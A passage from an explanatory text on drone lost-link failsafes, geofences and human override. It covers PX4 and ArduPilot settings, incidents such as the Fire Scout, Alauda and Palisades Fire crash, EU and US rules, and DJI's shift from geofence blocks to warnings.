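| Time spent holding position before the failsafe action | `COM_FAIL_ACT_T` | 5 s | 0–25 s |
| Action after losing the sticks | `NAV_RCL_ACT` | Return | From holding to terminating the flight |
| Action after losing the ground station | `NAV_DLL_ACT` | None | From none to terminating the flight |
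| Stick movement that gives the pilot control | `COM_RC_STICK_OV` | 30% | 5–80% |

With these settings, a multicopter (a drone with several rotors) that loses its pilot's signal goes through the following steps:

1. For half a second, it continues to obey the last stick position it received.
2. It then stops and hovers for five seconds, in case the signal comes back.
3. At 5.5 seconds, it begins to fly home.

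The first timer has to be short because the drone is still carrying out an old command. The second can be longer because the drone is hovering, or circling if it is a fixed-wing drone, which can't hover. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* suggests lengthening this timer for long-range flights, where the signal is often intermittent.

More surprisingly, PX4 by default takes no action if the link to the ground station fails. This suits a pilot who flies with the sticks and uses the laptop only as a display, but it leaves someone who controls the drone from the laptop without the protection that a failsafe should provide.

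When a drone running ArduPilot loses contact with its operator, the software waits for the time set in `RC_FS_TIMEOUT` before it responds. The default is one second, according to *ArduPilot飞控之FAILSAFE机制*, a Chinese guide to the software. The owner uses `FS_THR_ENABLE` to choose whether the drone then returns home, lands, brakes, or retraces its outbound path. `FS_OPTIONS` can instead let it carry on with a pre-programmed mission or continue a landing it has already begun.

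In two of ArduPilot's manual flight modes, the autopilot stops the motors at once if the link fails while the throttle is at its minimum. This is sensible for a drone on the ground, but a pilot may also close the throttle to descend quickly, in which case the failsafe would stop the motors in mid-air.

### Getting control back

If the signal returns during PX4's five-second hold, moving the sticks does nothing, but the pilot can switch to another flight mode. Once the drone has begun to fly home, the pilot can regain control immediately by moving the sticks more than 30%. ArduPilot stays in its failsafe mode after the signal returns. To resume the previous mode, the pilot has to move the mode switch to another position and back.

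Stick override is quick and doesn't require the pilot to remember the manual, but a pilot who is still moving the sticks when the signal returns could cancel the flight home by accident. If the link then fails again, the drone has to restart the sequence, possibly from farther away. ArduPilot's switch makes this accidental override less likely, but a pilot who doesn't know about it may think the drone is still out of contact and lose valuable seconds, which in effect blocks the override.

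PX4 also disables stick override when the drone is responding to a critically low battery. The pilot may not know how little charge is left, which is a reason to make overriding harder. But if the drone is heading for a tree, the pilot will need to find the mode switch before they can steer away.

### What a short or long delay costs

Suppose a multicopter is 2 km from home, flies at 10 metres per second and can stay in the air for 20 minutes on a full battery. It has been out of contact for half a second. Assume that 98% of dropouts that last this long are temporary, and that the remaining time until the link returns is exponentially distributed with a mean of 3 seconds. In the other 2%, the link never returns.

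| Further wait before returning home | Needless returns per 1,000 dropouts | Battery used while waiting | Distance covered if the drone flies on instead of hovering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 980 | 0% | 0 m |
| 2 s | 503 | 0.2% | 20 m |
| 5 s | 185 | 0.4% | 50 m |
| 10 s | 35 | 0.8% | 100 m |
| 25 s | Fewer than 1 | 2.1% | 250 m |

A needless return uses far more battery than the wait that would have prevented it. Flying home and back out takes 400 seconds and uses a third of the battery. If saving battery were the only aim, and nobody cancelled a return after the link came back, the best wait would be about 26 seconds, slightly more than PX4 allows. An attentive pilot would cancel many needless returns within seconds, which reduces the battery wasted by a shorter wait, but someone supervising a dozen drones might not react so quickly.

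The drone should hover while it waits because, as the distance column shows, a drone that keeps following an old command for 25 seconds may fly 250 metres towards a road or a runway. Hovering for that long uses a little charge. PX4's ground-station timer is riskier because the drone continues its mission until the timer runs out, which is acceptable if the mission was safe to begin with.

Late in the flight, the same wait may leave the drone without enough battery to get home. A drone that has 210 seconds of battery left and needs 200 to fly home would come down about 150 metres short if it first hovered for 25 seconds. PX4 can prevent this by starting the return when the remaining flight time falls to the time needed to get home from the drone's current position. But the owner has to switch this function on, and according to PX4, it neither triggers nor gives a warning if the software has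 no estimate of the remaining flight time. For some batteries, the software has no estimate until the owner enters their capacity.

Real dropouts probably don't follow such a neat curve. A drone behind a hill may lose contact for a minute, and waiting a few seconds would not prevent a needless return. An operator who has logged the dropouts on a regular route can replace the assumed figures with measured ones.

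### When flying home is the wrong choice

Returning home after losing contact works well in open country. The drone usually climbs to a set height and then flies straight back, so the operator has to choose a height above every obstacle on the way. A drone inspecting the underside of a bridge would hit the bridge as it climbed. Returning can also be unsafe if the drone took off from a boat that has since moved, or if the landing site is now full of people.

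A climbing drone may also enter the path of a low-flying helicopter, and returning drones can get in each other's way. If a mobile phone mast fails and ten delivery drones lose contact together, a simple return rule sends them all to the same depot at the same time, much as the San Francisco blackout stopped hundreds of robotaxis at once. Separate return heights and a landing queue would help, but the company has to program them in advance.

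Each alternative suits different circumstances:

- Retracing the outward path avoids obstacles the drone has already passed, though it does nothing about a helicopter that has arrived since.
- Flying to a prepared emergency landing site shortens the journey, provided somebody has checked the site.
- Landing on the spot gets the drone out of the air quickly but is dangerous over a road or a lake.
- Continuing the mission makes sense for a delivery drone that is 300 metres from its destination and 6 km from its depot.

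A drone that has lost its position as well as its link may be unable to return. ArduPilot lands if it can't use its satellite position to return. PX4 tries to return, then to land, and finally just to descend.

Several faults at once can also lead to a poor choice. PX4 ranks its actions by severity, from a warning through holding, returning and landing to stopping the motors and terminating the flight, and carries out the most severe one that any fault has triggered. Suppose the owner has chosen "return" for loss of the manual control signal and "land" for loss of the ground station link. A drone that loses both will land wherever it is, and a single radio fault could plausibly cut both links. This rule is predictable, which helps with testing, but landing is not always safer than returning, for example when the drone is over a river.

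Predictability is especially important near crewed aircraft, because air traffic controllers can clear a path for a drone only if they know where it will go. In the United States, a drone with a transponder can broadcast the code 7400 to alert controllers that it has lost contact with its operator, but they still depend on the drone following its plan.

### The Fire Scout that didn't turn back

On 2 August 2010, US Navy operators lost their link to an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter weighing more than a tonne, about 75 minutes into a test flight in Maryland. The drone should have flown back and landed by itself. Instead, it flew about 37 km north-northwest at 17,000 feet and entered restricted airspace near Washington.

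The operators switched to another ground control station, restored the link and brought the helicopter back safely. The Navy blamed a software problem and grounded its other Fire Scouts. A different timer delay would not have helped, because the drone didn't carry out the action that was supposed to follow.

The operators regained their override through the second ground station because the fault didn't prevent the helicopter from accepting a new connection. If its receiver had failed, they could only have hoped that the software would recover before the helicopter ran out of fuel or reached other aircraft. A flight test should therefore include deliberately cutting the link, in a place where a drone that ignores its failsafe can do little harm. ArduPilot tells owners to try a milder version of this test on the ground by switching off the transmitter and checking that the autopilot changes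 mode.

### Terminating the flight

When a drone can't be trusted to fly anywhere, the last resort is to bring it down. PX4 can do this by disarming, which stops the motors, or by flight termination, which switches off the flight controls and sets every output to a predetermined value. Flight termination can also release a parachute this way. A pilot can also stop the motors with a kill switch, if the owner has set one up.

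If a pilot flips PX4's kill switch by accident, flipping it back within five seconds restarts the motors. Without air resistance, a drone would take about five seconds to fall from 120 metres, the usual legal height limit for small drones in Europe and the United States. If it had been flying forwards at 10 metres per second, it would land about 50 metres farther on.

Automatic termination is harder to justify, because a false alarm destroys a working drone and may injure someone below. PX4 can terminate a flight when it detects that the drone has flipped over or lost height, but this feature is off by default. A parachute makes termination easier to justify, though the drone still comes down wherever the wind carries it.

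On 4 July 2019, during a demonstration at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England, a remote pilot lost control of an Alauda Airspeeder Mk II, a 95 kg scale model of a flying racing car. The pilot confirmed the loss of control and then operated the kill switch, which had no effect. The Airspeeder climbed to about 8,000 feet and entered a holding area for airliners waiting to land at Gatwick. When its battery ran out, it fell into a field about 40 metres from occupied houses and 700 metres outside its permitted area. Nobody was hurt.

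Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch found that the aircraft had not been designed, built or tested to any recognisable engineering standard. The Civil Aviation Authority had allowed the flights on the basis of a written safety case containing statements that investigators showed to be untrue. The argument for letting a heavy experimental aircraft fly near people relied partly on a kill switch, so the switch's reliability mattered more than that of almost any other component.

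A kill switch is more reliable if the drone terminates its flight whenever it stops receiving a "continue" signal, because a failed radio then can't keep it in the air. But every long dropout would also cause a crash. Based on the figures in the table, a drone that terminated its flight after 10 seconds without a signal would come down needlessly 35 times in 1,000 dropouts. A separate termination radio, with its own frequency and power supply, reduces that number while still avoiding relying on a single link.

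### Watchkeeper and the two landings

An override can go wrong even when the operator still has contact with the drone. The British Army's Watchkeeper, a surveillance drone with a wingspan of about 11 metres, lands automatically while its crew monitors it from a ground station. Military inquiries into two crashes at West Wales Airport found that the crew's commands and the landing software had interacted in ways that contributed to the crashes.

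In October 2014, the crew of WK031, a Watchkeeper drone, selected a "master override" to stop the automation from interrupting the landing. This disabled some of the automatic protections. As the drone came in to land, its computer wrongly registered that it had touched down and lowered the nose while it was still in the air. The override had removed a safeguard against this mistake, and the drone hit the runway.

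In June 2018, another Watchkeeper, WK050, touched down farther along the runway than intended. The computer didn't detect the landing in time, so it automatically began a go-around, a climb to attempt the landing again. When the crew saw the drone leave the runway for the grass, they cut its engine, but it was already airborne again. It glided across a road and crashed into a tree.

Cutting the engine would have been right if the drone had still been rolling on the grass. The crew's command was a wrong override because it reached the drone a moment after the automation had changed the situation. If the crew had done nothing, the drone might well have completed the go-around, although this is uncertain because it had already left the runway.

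The system could refuse to cut the engine in flight, but this would rely on the same touchdown detection that failed in both accidents. If the system failed to detect a landing, it would block the command just when the crew needed to stop the drone. A large message stating that a go-around has begun would be less risky, since it leaves the crew in charge. It would have to appear quickly, because a person watching a drone leave the runway has perhaps a second or two to read it.

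### What European rules require

EU drone rules require a procedure for lost contact but set no time limit. Under Delegated Regulation 2019/945, untethered drones in classes C1 to C3, which include most camera drones from 250 grams to 25 kg, must have a reliable and predictable way to recover the link. If that fails, they must end the flight in a way that reduces the danger to people in the air and on the ground. The manufacturer decides how long the drone waits and whether it then returns, lands or does something else.

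This flexibility is reasonable, since a drone over a vineyard and one beside an airport shouldn't respond to lost contact in the same way. But an operator who switches to another make of drone has to learn a new sequence. A common display showing the time left before the failsafe begins, and the action that will follow, would help operators without requiring every drone to behave the same way.

The requirements are stricter for classes C5 and C6, which cover some higher-risk operations. The remote pilot must have a way to end the flight that works, and can be activated, independently of the automatic flight controls. It must force the drone down and prevent it from flying sideways under power. The Alauda case shows why independence matters, though independence doesn't ensure that either system is well built.

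Implementing Regulation 2019/947 requires pilots in the lowest-risk "open" category to be able to keep control of the drone except when the link is lost. It defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene, so a drone on a pre-programmed route isn't autonomous as long as somebody can redirect it. An operator who wants to fly a drone that nobody can redirect needs approval in a category with closer oversight.

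### Part 108 in the United States

American companies that want to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight have mostly needed individual waivers from Part 107, the existing rules for small drones. Part 107 requires the pilot to ensure that the drone will pose no undue hazard if the pilot loses control of it for any reason. In August 2025, the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* proposed a new Part 108 to make such flights routine at low altitude.

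The FAA's Part 108 rule was still not final in early December 2026. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, it had been under White House review since 10 July, and the law required the FAA to issue it by 7 December. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that a transport department official expected the final text to stay close to what was already public. The requirements below come from the proposal and could still change.

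The proposal requires "adequate communications coverage" for the flight. Autonomy Global's *Clear Words, Safer Skies*, a trade commentary, objects that the proposal gives no threshold and suggests, as an example, a link that works more than 99% of the time. A percentage would be easier to check, but it wouldn't determine how the drone behaves. On a 20-minute flight, 1% is 12 seconds. Forty gaps of 0.3 seconds would never trigger PX4's default timeout for lost stick input, but during a single 12-second gap the drone would start flying home before the link returned. A useful standard would also limit the length of a single gap.

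DroneUp, a drone delivery company, reads the proposal as prohibiting control links on unlicensed radio frequencies, and supports the ban because nobody can guarantee that those frequencies will be free of interference. Licensed frequencies should make accidental dropouts rarer, but drones still need a failsafe because a hill can block the signal on any frequency they use.

The FAA has been more explicit about lost links when approving individual designs. Its airworthiness criteria for delivery drones such as the Matternet M2 require a drone that loses its link to respond automatically and immediately with a safe, predetermined flight, loiter, landing or termination. Hovering first, as PX4 does, can satisfy this requirement because loitering is permitted. The manufacturer must describe the chosen action in the flight manual.

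Part 108 would also change how a person overrides a drone. A "flight coordinator" would monitor the drones and could intervene, but Commercial UAV News' *How the Drone Industry Is Responding to the BVLOS NPRM* notes that nobody would have physical control of the aircraft. Coordinators would give high-level commands through an automated system (DLA Piper, 2025). They might tell a drone to return or land, but wouldn't steer it. They would need training but not a remote pilot's certificate, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*.

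Industry groups told the FAA that this would in effect rule out traditional manual control, and DroneUp opposes abolishing the remote pilot's role. Their concern is partly justified, because a drone that can't recognise a crane in its path may hit it when commanded to return home, whereas a pilot with a camera and manual controls could fly round it. However, manual flying requires a fast, continuous radio link, and a coordinator who supervises many drones would rarely have the practice or attention to do it well. A command such as "land" needs only one message, so it may still work over a link too poor for manual flying.

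A compromise would keep manual control for drones with a suitable link and a trained pilot on duty, without requiring it of every operator. With good records, the FAA could better judge whether manual control is needed. Crowell & Moring's summary lists unplanned landings and loss of control among the events operators would have to report. A drone that flew home needlessly and landed on its own pad might count as neither. The most common false takeovers could therefore go unreported unless the FAA also asks operators how often each failsafe was triggered.

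## Geofences that warn and geofences that refuse

A drone's failsafe takes over when the operator loses contact with the drone, but a geofence can stop a drone even while the operator is connected and deliberately steering it forwards. For about a decade, the Chinese company DJI, the world's largest drone manufacturer, sold drones with geofences that blocked them from entering airports and other sensitive places. In January 2025, it replaced those blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss.

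### Position, boundary, margin and action

A geofence depends on an estimate of the drone's position and a stored boundary. As Fortune (2015) explains, DJI's version compares the position from the drone's satellite receiver with a map of no-fly zones. Because a moving drone can't stop instantly, the software has to act some distance before the boundary. This distance is the margin. Once the drone reaches it, the software can respond in several ways:

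- **Warn.** The pilot sees or hears an alert and decides what to do.
- **Stop.** A multicopter brakes and hovers, and the pilot can still fly it back the way it came.
- **Return.** The drone flies home, which goes wrong if home is on the far side of the forbidden area.
- **Land.** The drone comes down where it is. If it is already inside an airport's boundary, that may be on a runway.

The software can also refuse to start the motors if the drone is inside a forbidden area before take-off.

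The margin has to cover the distance the drone flies before it begins to brake, the distance it needs to stop, and any error in its estimated position:

**margin = vt + v²/2a + e**

Here v is the speed, t the delay, a the deceleration and e the allowance for position error. A drone flying at 15 metres per second with a delay of 0.5 seconds covers 7.5 metres before it brakes. Braking at 5 metres per second squared takes another 22.5 metres. Adding 5 metres for position error gives a margin of 35 metres.

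Doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance. With the other figures unchanged, the margin is 10 metres at 5 metres per second and 55 metres at 20. Software that recalculates the margin from the drone's current speed can therefore let a slow inspection drone work close to a boundary and still stop a fast one in time.

A fixed-wing drone has to turn away instead of stopping. At 15 metres per second and a 30° bank, its turning circle has a radius of about 40 metres, so a drone flying straight at the boundary needs a margin of about 52 metres.

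A warning has to come much earlier than an automatic stop because the pilot needs time to take over, and it works only if the pilot obeys it. If the pilot takes 3 seconds to respond, the total delay is 3.5 seconds and the multicopter needs 80 metres to stop instead of 35.

A larger margin prevents more breaches but also stops more drones that would have turned away anyway. The next table uses a fixed margin and the same drone, which needs 30 metres to react and brake. It assumes normally distributed position errors with a standard deviation of 3 metres. The last column assumes that pilots who mean to stay outside would turn back at distances spread evenly between 0 and 200 metres from the boundary.

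| Margin | Breaches per 1,000 flights straight at the boundary | Needless stops per 1,000 flights that would have turned back |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 500 | 150 |
| 35 m | 48 | 175 |
| 40 m | Fewer than 1 | 200 |
| 50 m | Fewer than 1 | 250 |
| 100 m | Fewer than 1 | 500 |

Increasing the distance from 35 to 40 metres prevents almost all the remaining breaches but causes 25 more needless stops. Increasing it further to 100 metres prevents almost no more breaches and stops another 300 harmless flights.

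Real position errors are less regular. Tall buildings reflect satellite signals, which can occasionally shift the estimated position by tens of metres, and an attacker can falsify the position altogether. The map can also be wrong or out of date, and a margin of this size can't make up for a restriction the drone has never downloaded.

A geofence that refuses can also block a correct override, such as a swerve away from a low helicopter. The designer could let a pilot cross the boundary by holding the stick toward it for a second or two, but an impatient pilot could also use this to cross without good reason.

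### The White House crash and stricter fences

DJI introduced its geofencing system in 2013, when someone with no training could buy a drone in a shop and fly it within half an hour. On 26 January 2015, a DJI drone crashed on the White House grounds. Two days later, Kedmey (2015) reported that DJI would disable its drones within 15.5 miles (25 km) of downtown Washington and add no-fly zones around more than 10,000 airports.

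The operator had launched the drone from a nearby apartment, so a geofence that blocked take-off across the city would have prevented the flight. DJI planned to deliver the new boundary in a software update that it called mandatory, but the boundary could protect the White House only from drones that had received the update.

A fence that only stopped drones at the edge of the grounds would have been less dependable. Federal prosecutors decided not to charge the operator after a forensic examination found that the drone was not responding to its controller when it crashed. If the fault had also affected the drone's navigation or flight controls, a fence might not have stopped it either. Blocking take-off avoids this problem because the software acts while the drone is still on the ground.

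The drawback was that the ban covered almost 2,000 square kilometres, most of it far from the White House. A circle that size has little to do with stopping distance. It keeps people from launching anywhere in the region, even to film their own garden.

### How pilots unlocked the zones

DJI soon had to make exceptions. In November 2015 it announced a version of its geofencing system that would let pilots with verified accounts unlock some areas themselves, according to Fortune. The update would also add temporary restrictions, for example above forest fires.

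By 2021 the procedure for unlocking a no-fly zone depended on the type of zone, according to Esri's *Unlock DJI No-Fly Zones in Site Scan Flight for ArcGIS* (2021), a guide for users of a mapping app.

| Zone | What the pilot had to do |
|---|---|
| Warning Zone or Enhanced Warning Zone | Nothing |
| Authorization Zone | Unlock it with a verified DJI account |
| Restricted Zone | Apply to DJI, wait for permission, then enable the unlock in the app |

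DJI's Restricted Zones followed the approval rule from Sheridan and Verplank's scale, except that the manufacturer had to give the approval. If DJI didn't answer, the drone stayed on the ground, even if the pilot already had government permission to fly.

That happened often enough to cause complaints. In the United States, a pilot who wants to fly near an airport can get permission almost instantly through LAANC, an automated system that grants access to controlled airspace. DJI had an employee review every application. In Hollister's interview for The Verge, *DJI explains why it won't stop drones from flying*, DJI's head of global policy, Adam Welsh, says the company tried to answer within an hour. A roof surveyor with a one-hour slot from the FAA could therefore lose all of it even when DJI met its target. Welsh estimated that about half of US urban areas lie in controlled airspace.

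Police and firefighters had a stronger complaint. Wayne Baker, who manages DJI's work with emergency services, told Hollister that some agencies ran into restrictions weekly or even daily. DJI had set up a programme to give them easier access, but pilots still had trouble when they helped in another area or changed their login. Baker gave the example of an autistic child who goes missing in bad weather.

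Delay matters in such a search because the search area grows with the square of the time if the child walks away at a steady speed in an unknown direction. A drone that takes off 90 minutes after the child disappears has to cover nine times as much ground as one that takes off after 30 minutes.

DJI could not cite a case in which an unlocking delay had led to a death. Baker said people could "reasonably infer" that delays had reduced someone's chances. That is plausible, given that the company lists more than 1,000 rescues involving drones since 2013, but the list doesn't show how many searches started late or what difference the delays made. As with false takeovers in cars, there is seldom a record of what would have happened if the override had not been blocked.

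### Warnings instead of refusals

On 13 January 2025, DJI began replacing its own US geofencing map with FAA data. DJI (2025) announced that former Restricted Zones would appear as Enhanced Warning Zones, where the app alerts the pilot but does not stop the drone. DJI had begun making the change in Britain, Belgium, Germany and France a year earlier. Pilots got the new map by connecting the app to the internet and accepting an update, so those who ignored it presumably kept the old restrictions for a while.

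Apart from the delays, DJI gave three main reasons:

- Aviation law makes the operator responsible. Welsh compared a drone to a Cessna, which doesn't stop its pilot from entering restricted airspace.
- The old zones followed international airport templates that didn't always match the FAA's map, so pilots were unsure where they could fly.
- A geofence "was never going to stop a bad actor". Welsh pointed out that a pilot could wrap the satellite receiver in foil.

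The comparison with a Cessna overlooks that its pilot has a licence and has learned to read airspace charts, while a drone's owner may be flying for the first time. Welsh is right about determined offenders. AFOSI's *Chinese national sentenced following drone flight during restricted launch*, an account from US Air Force investigators, describes a man who flew over a space base in California after searching for its drone rules and discussing software hacks for altitude limits. But DJI had built the fence mainly for people who didn't know the rules, and airports still need protection from them even if criminals can defeat the fence with foil.

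Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, made a similar objection. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) quotes him calling the change "a remarkable shift" that could have an enormous impact, especially among pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. Mary-Lou Smulders of Dedrone, which has a commercial interest because it sells drone detection equipment, told Commercial UAV News that she was concerned about airports, where pilots previously had to ask for permission in a separate app.

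DJI replied to critics that the system had always been "an education - not enforcement - tool". This is hard to reconcile with a drone that would not take off until an employee approved the flight. The company also said that the change in Europe had produced "no evidence of increased risk", but gave no figures.

Welsh argued that regulators had more than ten years to make geofencing compulsory but chose other measures, such as Remote ID, a broadcast that works like a number plate. Hollister asked whether they had held back because most drones already had DJI's geofence. Welsh rejected this explanation because depending on DJI's geofence would have left other manufacturers' drones free to fly anywhere. Whatever the regulators' reasons, one company could withdraw a safeguard that millions of people had come to rely on. The FAA told Hunterbrook, for *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer,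 No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*, that it does not require geofencing.

Remote ID helps the police find a pilot after an offence and may deter some people, but unlike a geofence that blocks flight, it can't stop a drone. US rules don't require it for recreational drones under 250 grams, which beginners are most likely to buy.

DJI could have kept refusing flights and still removed most of the delay. After measuring drone flights near an airport in 2018, researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University recommended connecting manufacturers' geofences to LAANC, so that an authorised pilot would get an unlock code along with the permission. This would have spared the roof surveyor the second application. A fire crew without a mobile signal would have benefited less, so emergency services would also have needed a long-lasting unlock that worked offline.

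According to Hollister, DJI also considered continuing to block flights at a few of the most sensitive sites, but decided that even this would take responsibility away from the operator. The principle is consistent, but it is a weak reason to let drones fly over the White House. Few people have a legitimate reason to fly there, so a refusal would block hardly any correct overrides, while a single breach could do great harm.

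### The drone over the Palisades Fire

On 9 January 2025, four days before the US change took effect, a DJI drone hit an aircraft that was fighting the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. U.S. Attorney's Office's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025) gives the facts that the pilot, Peter Akemann, later admitted:

1. Akemann launched the drone from the top of a car park in Santa Monica to look at the damage from the fire.
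2. He flew it at least 2,500 metres towards the fire and lost sight of it.
3. It hit a Super Scooper, a water-dropping plane on loan from Quebec with two crew members on board.

The FAA had banned drones from the area. The impact made a hole of about 8 by 15 centimetres in the plane's left wing, but it landed safely. According to NBC 7 San Diego, officials halted all other aerial firefighting until they had checked for more drones. Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025) reports that a judge sentenced Akemann to two weeks in prison and ordered him to pay a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution. The restitution covered the repairs and the rent for the four days the plane was out of service.

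DJI's reversal can't have caused this crash, because the older system was still in effect. According to Courthouse News' *LA County man admits to flying drone over Palisades Fire* (2025), Akemann's lawyers blamed that system, saying that he relied on the drone's geofence and that it failed.

Welsh told Hollister that DJI had placed a self-unlocking zone over the fires, which any pilot with a verified account could have unlocked, and that a temporary restriction reaches a drone only if the owner connects it to the internet. The public accounts don't establish whether Akemann's drone lacked the restriction, he unlocked the zone, or the software malfunctioned.

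A geofence that had the current boundary and stopped the drone from crossing it could have prevented the collision, provided the plane was inside the restricted area. At 15 metres per second, the drone would have taken almost three minutes to fly 2,500 metres, so the software had plenty of time to act.

A warning would have been less reliable, even if Akemann had wanted to obey it. DroneXL (2025) reports that he told the court he lost control of the drone when the signal dropped. Without a signal, the app can't show where the drone is and the pilot can't turn it round. A boundary stored on the drone still works, because the drone needs only its own position and map. Returning home after losing the link might also have prevented the collision, but only if the drone's route avoided the plane.

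Welsh's main argument against a hard lock over a fire is that it could ground the drones of firefighters who had connected to the internet but miss those of onlookers who hadn't. This is a real problem with temporary restrictions, but DJI could reduce it by refusing take-off until the drone has downloaded the day's restrictions, with an exception for registered emergency crews. Hobbyists in remote places would then sometimes be unable to fly, although an app that accepted a map up to a day old would prevent most of that.

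Another case suggests that some people still expect geofences to stop them. On 4 September 2025, Devin Montgomery broke a temporary flight restriction around a federal immigration building in Portland, Oregon. In a letter filed in *United States v. Devin P. Montgomery*, his lawyer, Haub (2025), told the judge that Montgomery had believed his Chinese-made drone would not operate in a restricted area. The claim helps his defence, and the letter doesn't name the manufacturer. But someone who has read that drones won't enter such areas could naturally believe it. That belief makes removing a geofence more dangerous than never having had one, because a pilot who expects the drone to prevent illegal flights may not check what the law is.

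### What researchers have measured

No published study compares how often drones entered restricted US airspace before and after January 2025. The available measurements all come from the earlier period.

In May 2018, Embry-Riddle researchers put a receiver that detects DJI drones on a building near Daytona Beach International Airport. Over 13 days it recorded 192 flights by 73 drones, including one flight about 460 metres from a runway's approach path. According to AVweb's *ERAU Study Finds Drone Collision Risks Near Airports*, the researchers compared the flights with DJI's geofencing zones and concluded that zones that didn't restrict the drone's operation did little to deter pilots. *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope* (Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues, 2019) reached the same conclusion after assessing 93 potential violations.

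This is the best evidence against replacing refusals with warnings, because it compares the two in use, but it is still weak. DJI put its strictest zones closest to the runways, where many pilots would have stayed away anyway, so location may explain part of the difference. The researchers also did not observe pilots who saw a warning and decided not to take off, so the warnings may have deterred some flights that the data don't show.

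ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), an FAA-funded university study, checked drone flights around three airports in Indiana and Florida against the FAA's map of maximum drone altitudes. The flight data came from Remote ID signals collected between November 2023 and November 2024.

| Airport | Flights in the mapped area | Flights above the maximum |
|---|---|---|
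| Columbus, Indiana | 409 | 218 (53%) |
| Daytona Beach, Florida | 335 | 161 (48%) |
| Terre Haute, Indiana | 376 | 99 (26%) |

Altogether, 43% of these flights went too high while DJI's refusals were still in force. Some of the pilots may have had separate permission, and DJI's old zones didn't match the FAA's map, so many of the flights may never have reached a DJI fence. The figures therefore show how much the fences left uncontrolled, but not that the fences failed. ASSURE named the removal of DJI's geofencing as a further safety and security concern, but its data end about two months before the US change.

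The researchers could build on the study by running the same sensors at the same airports again and comparing flights inside DJI's former Restricted Zones with flights just outside them. Growing drone sales and the publicity about Los Angeles would have affected both groups, but only the former zones lost their geofence.

DJI made the change in stages in Europe. Britain and several EU countries switched in January 2024, Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg in June, and the remaining EU countries in January 2025. Researchers could also check whether incursions rose first in the countries that switched first. The comparison would be imperfect because DJI started with countries that already had digital maps meeting the technical standard, and those countries may also have had better enforcement.

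### What the law requires

The EU's Delegated Regulation 2019/945 requires drones in classes C1 to C3 to have a "geo-awareness" function that can load official maps, warn pilots of a possible airspace breach, and alert them when the drone's positioning is too poor for the function to work. The regulation doesn't require the drone to stop. If the manufacturer adds a function that stops it, that function must not endanger the flight and must clearly notify the pilot when it is keeping the drone out. Without that notice, pilots would probably mistake the intervention for a fault.

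The regulation is stricter with class C6, which covers some higher-risk flights beyond the pilot's sight. These drones must be able to keep themselves within a volume of airspace that the operator has programmed. Unlike DJI's fence, which kept drones out, this one keeps the drone in, and it suits the operator's interests because the operator draws the boundary. Drones under 250 grams in class C0 don't need geo-awareness, so a drone as light as the one in Los Angeles could legally fly in Europe without even a warning.

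China requires more of the drone itself. Its national regulations, in force since January 2024, define light and small drones partly by their ability to keep within permitted airspace. A compulsory standard, GB 42590-2023, has required an electronic fence since June 2024. But the same definitions require that a person be able to intervene at any time during flight. Manufacturers therefore have to provide both a fence and an override, and decide how they interact when a pilot tries to steer across the boundary.

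US law restricts where pilots may fly but does not require manufacturers to build drones that stay within those limits. A bill that would have made geofences compulsory stalled in 2015. In 2016, Congress told the FAA to create a process for operators of sites such as refineries, power stations and amusement parks to request drone restrictions overhead. An executive order of June 2025 directed the FAA to propose the rules needed for this process and to publish flight restrictions in an open format that geofencing software can use.

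Protecting more sites in this way would give the police clearer grounds to act, but it wouldn't change what a drone does at the boundary. And if it added thousands of sites to the map, pilots in industrial areas would see alerts on most flights and might dismiss them by habit. An open format would help more with the problem in Los Angeles, since any manufacturer could load a new restriction within minutes of publication.

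### Geofences for self-driving cars

A self-driving car's approved area is also a geofence, although the car is usually inside it and must not leave. At the boundary, the car must hand control to a person or stop. German law requires autonomous vehicles with nobody at the wheel to stop in a minimal risk condition when they reach the edge of their defined operating area.

The margin formula also works for cars. For a Level 3 car on a motorway, the delay is the ten-second wait for the driver, and the margin at 130 km/h is the 524 metres calculated earlier plus any position error. A robotaxi has no driver to wait for, so its delay is just the half-second or so before the brakes act. At 50 km/h, with gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared and 2 metres of position error, its margin is about 41 metres.

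A car that stops 41 metres before the boundary may block a traffic lane. Unlike a drone, which can hover almost anywhere, a car needs a suitable place to pull over. If the last such place is 800 metres before the boundary, the car has to stop there, whatever distance the formula gives. A company can avoid most of these stops by planning every route well inside the area.

Roadworks or a police officer may direct a self-driving car towards a street outside its approved area. If the car refuses to go, it could block the diversion for everyone else. The company could reduce this risk by mapping and testing a strip of streets beyond its normal service area and asking the regulator to approve both areas. The car could then follow the diversion slowly and pull over once it was out of the way.

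A geofence is sometimes set up around an area that a car has already entered. California law gives companies two minutes to direct their vehicles out of an emergency area, so the car has to leave rather than stop at once, preferably by a route that fire engines aren't using.

Preventing driver assistance from switching on is easier to get right, because the person is still driving. Since 2017 the NTSB has urged manufacturers to limit it to the conditions it was designed for. In Key Largo, a geofence could have kept Tesla's Autopilot off without any handover. George McGee might still have reached for his phone and driven through the junction, but he would have been less likely to think the car was watching the road for him.

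A map alone isn't always enough to determine which road a car is on. A service road may run 15 metres from a motorway, and a position error of that size could let a Level 3 system switch on beside a cycle lane. The car should also use its cameras to check for the road features the rule requires, such as a barrier between the two directions of traffic, and the system should stay off if what the cameras detect doesn't match the map.

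## When the override may come from an impostor

A self-driving car can use its cameras to detect errors in its map, but not to identify who sent it a command. It therefore needs another way to verify the sender, and any such check will sometimes lock out the rightful operator in an emergency, for example because a password has expired or a phone battery is dead.

### Refusing the operator or obeying the impostor

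Authentication is the check on a sender's identity. Like a collision warning, it can make two kinds of error. A false rejection refuses the rightful operator, and a false acceptance lets an impostor give orders.

Suppose a company's staff send 10,000 emergency commands a year and impostors make ten attempts. All the figures in this example are assumed.

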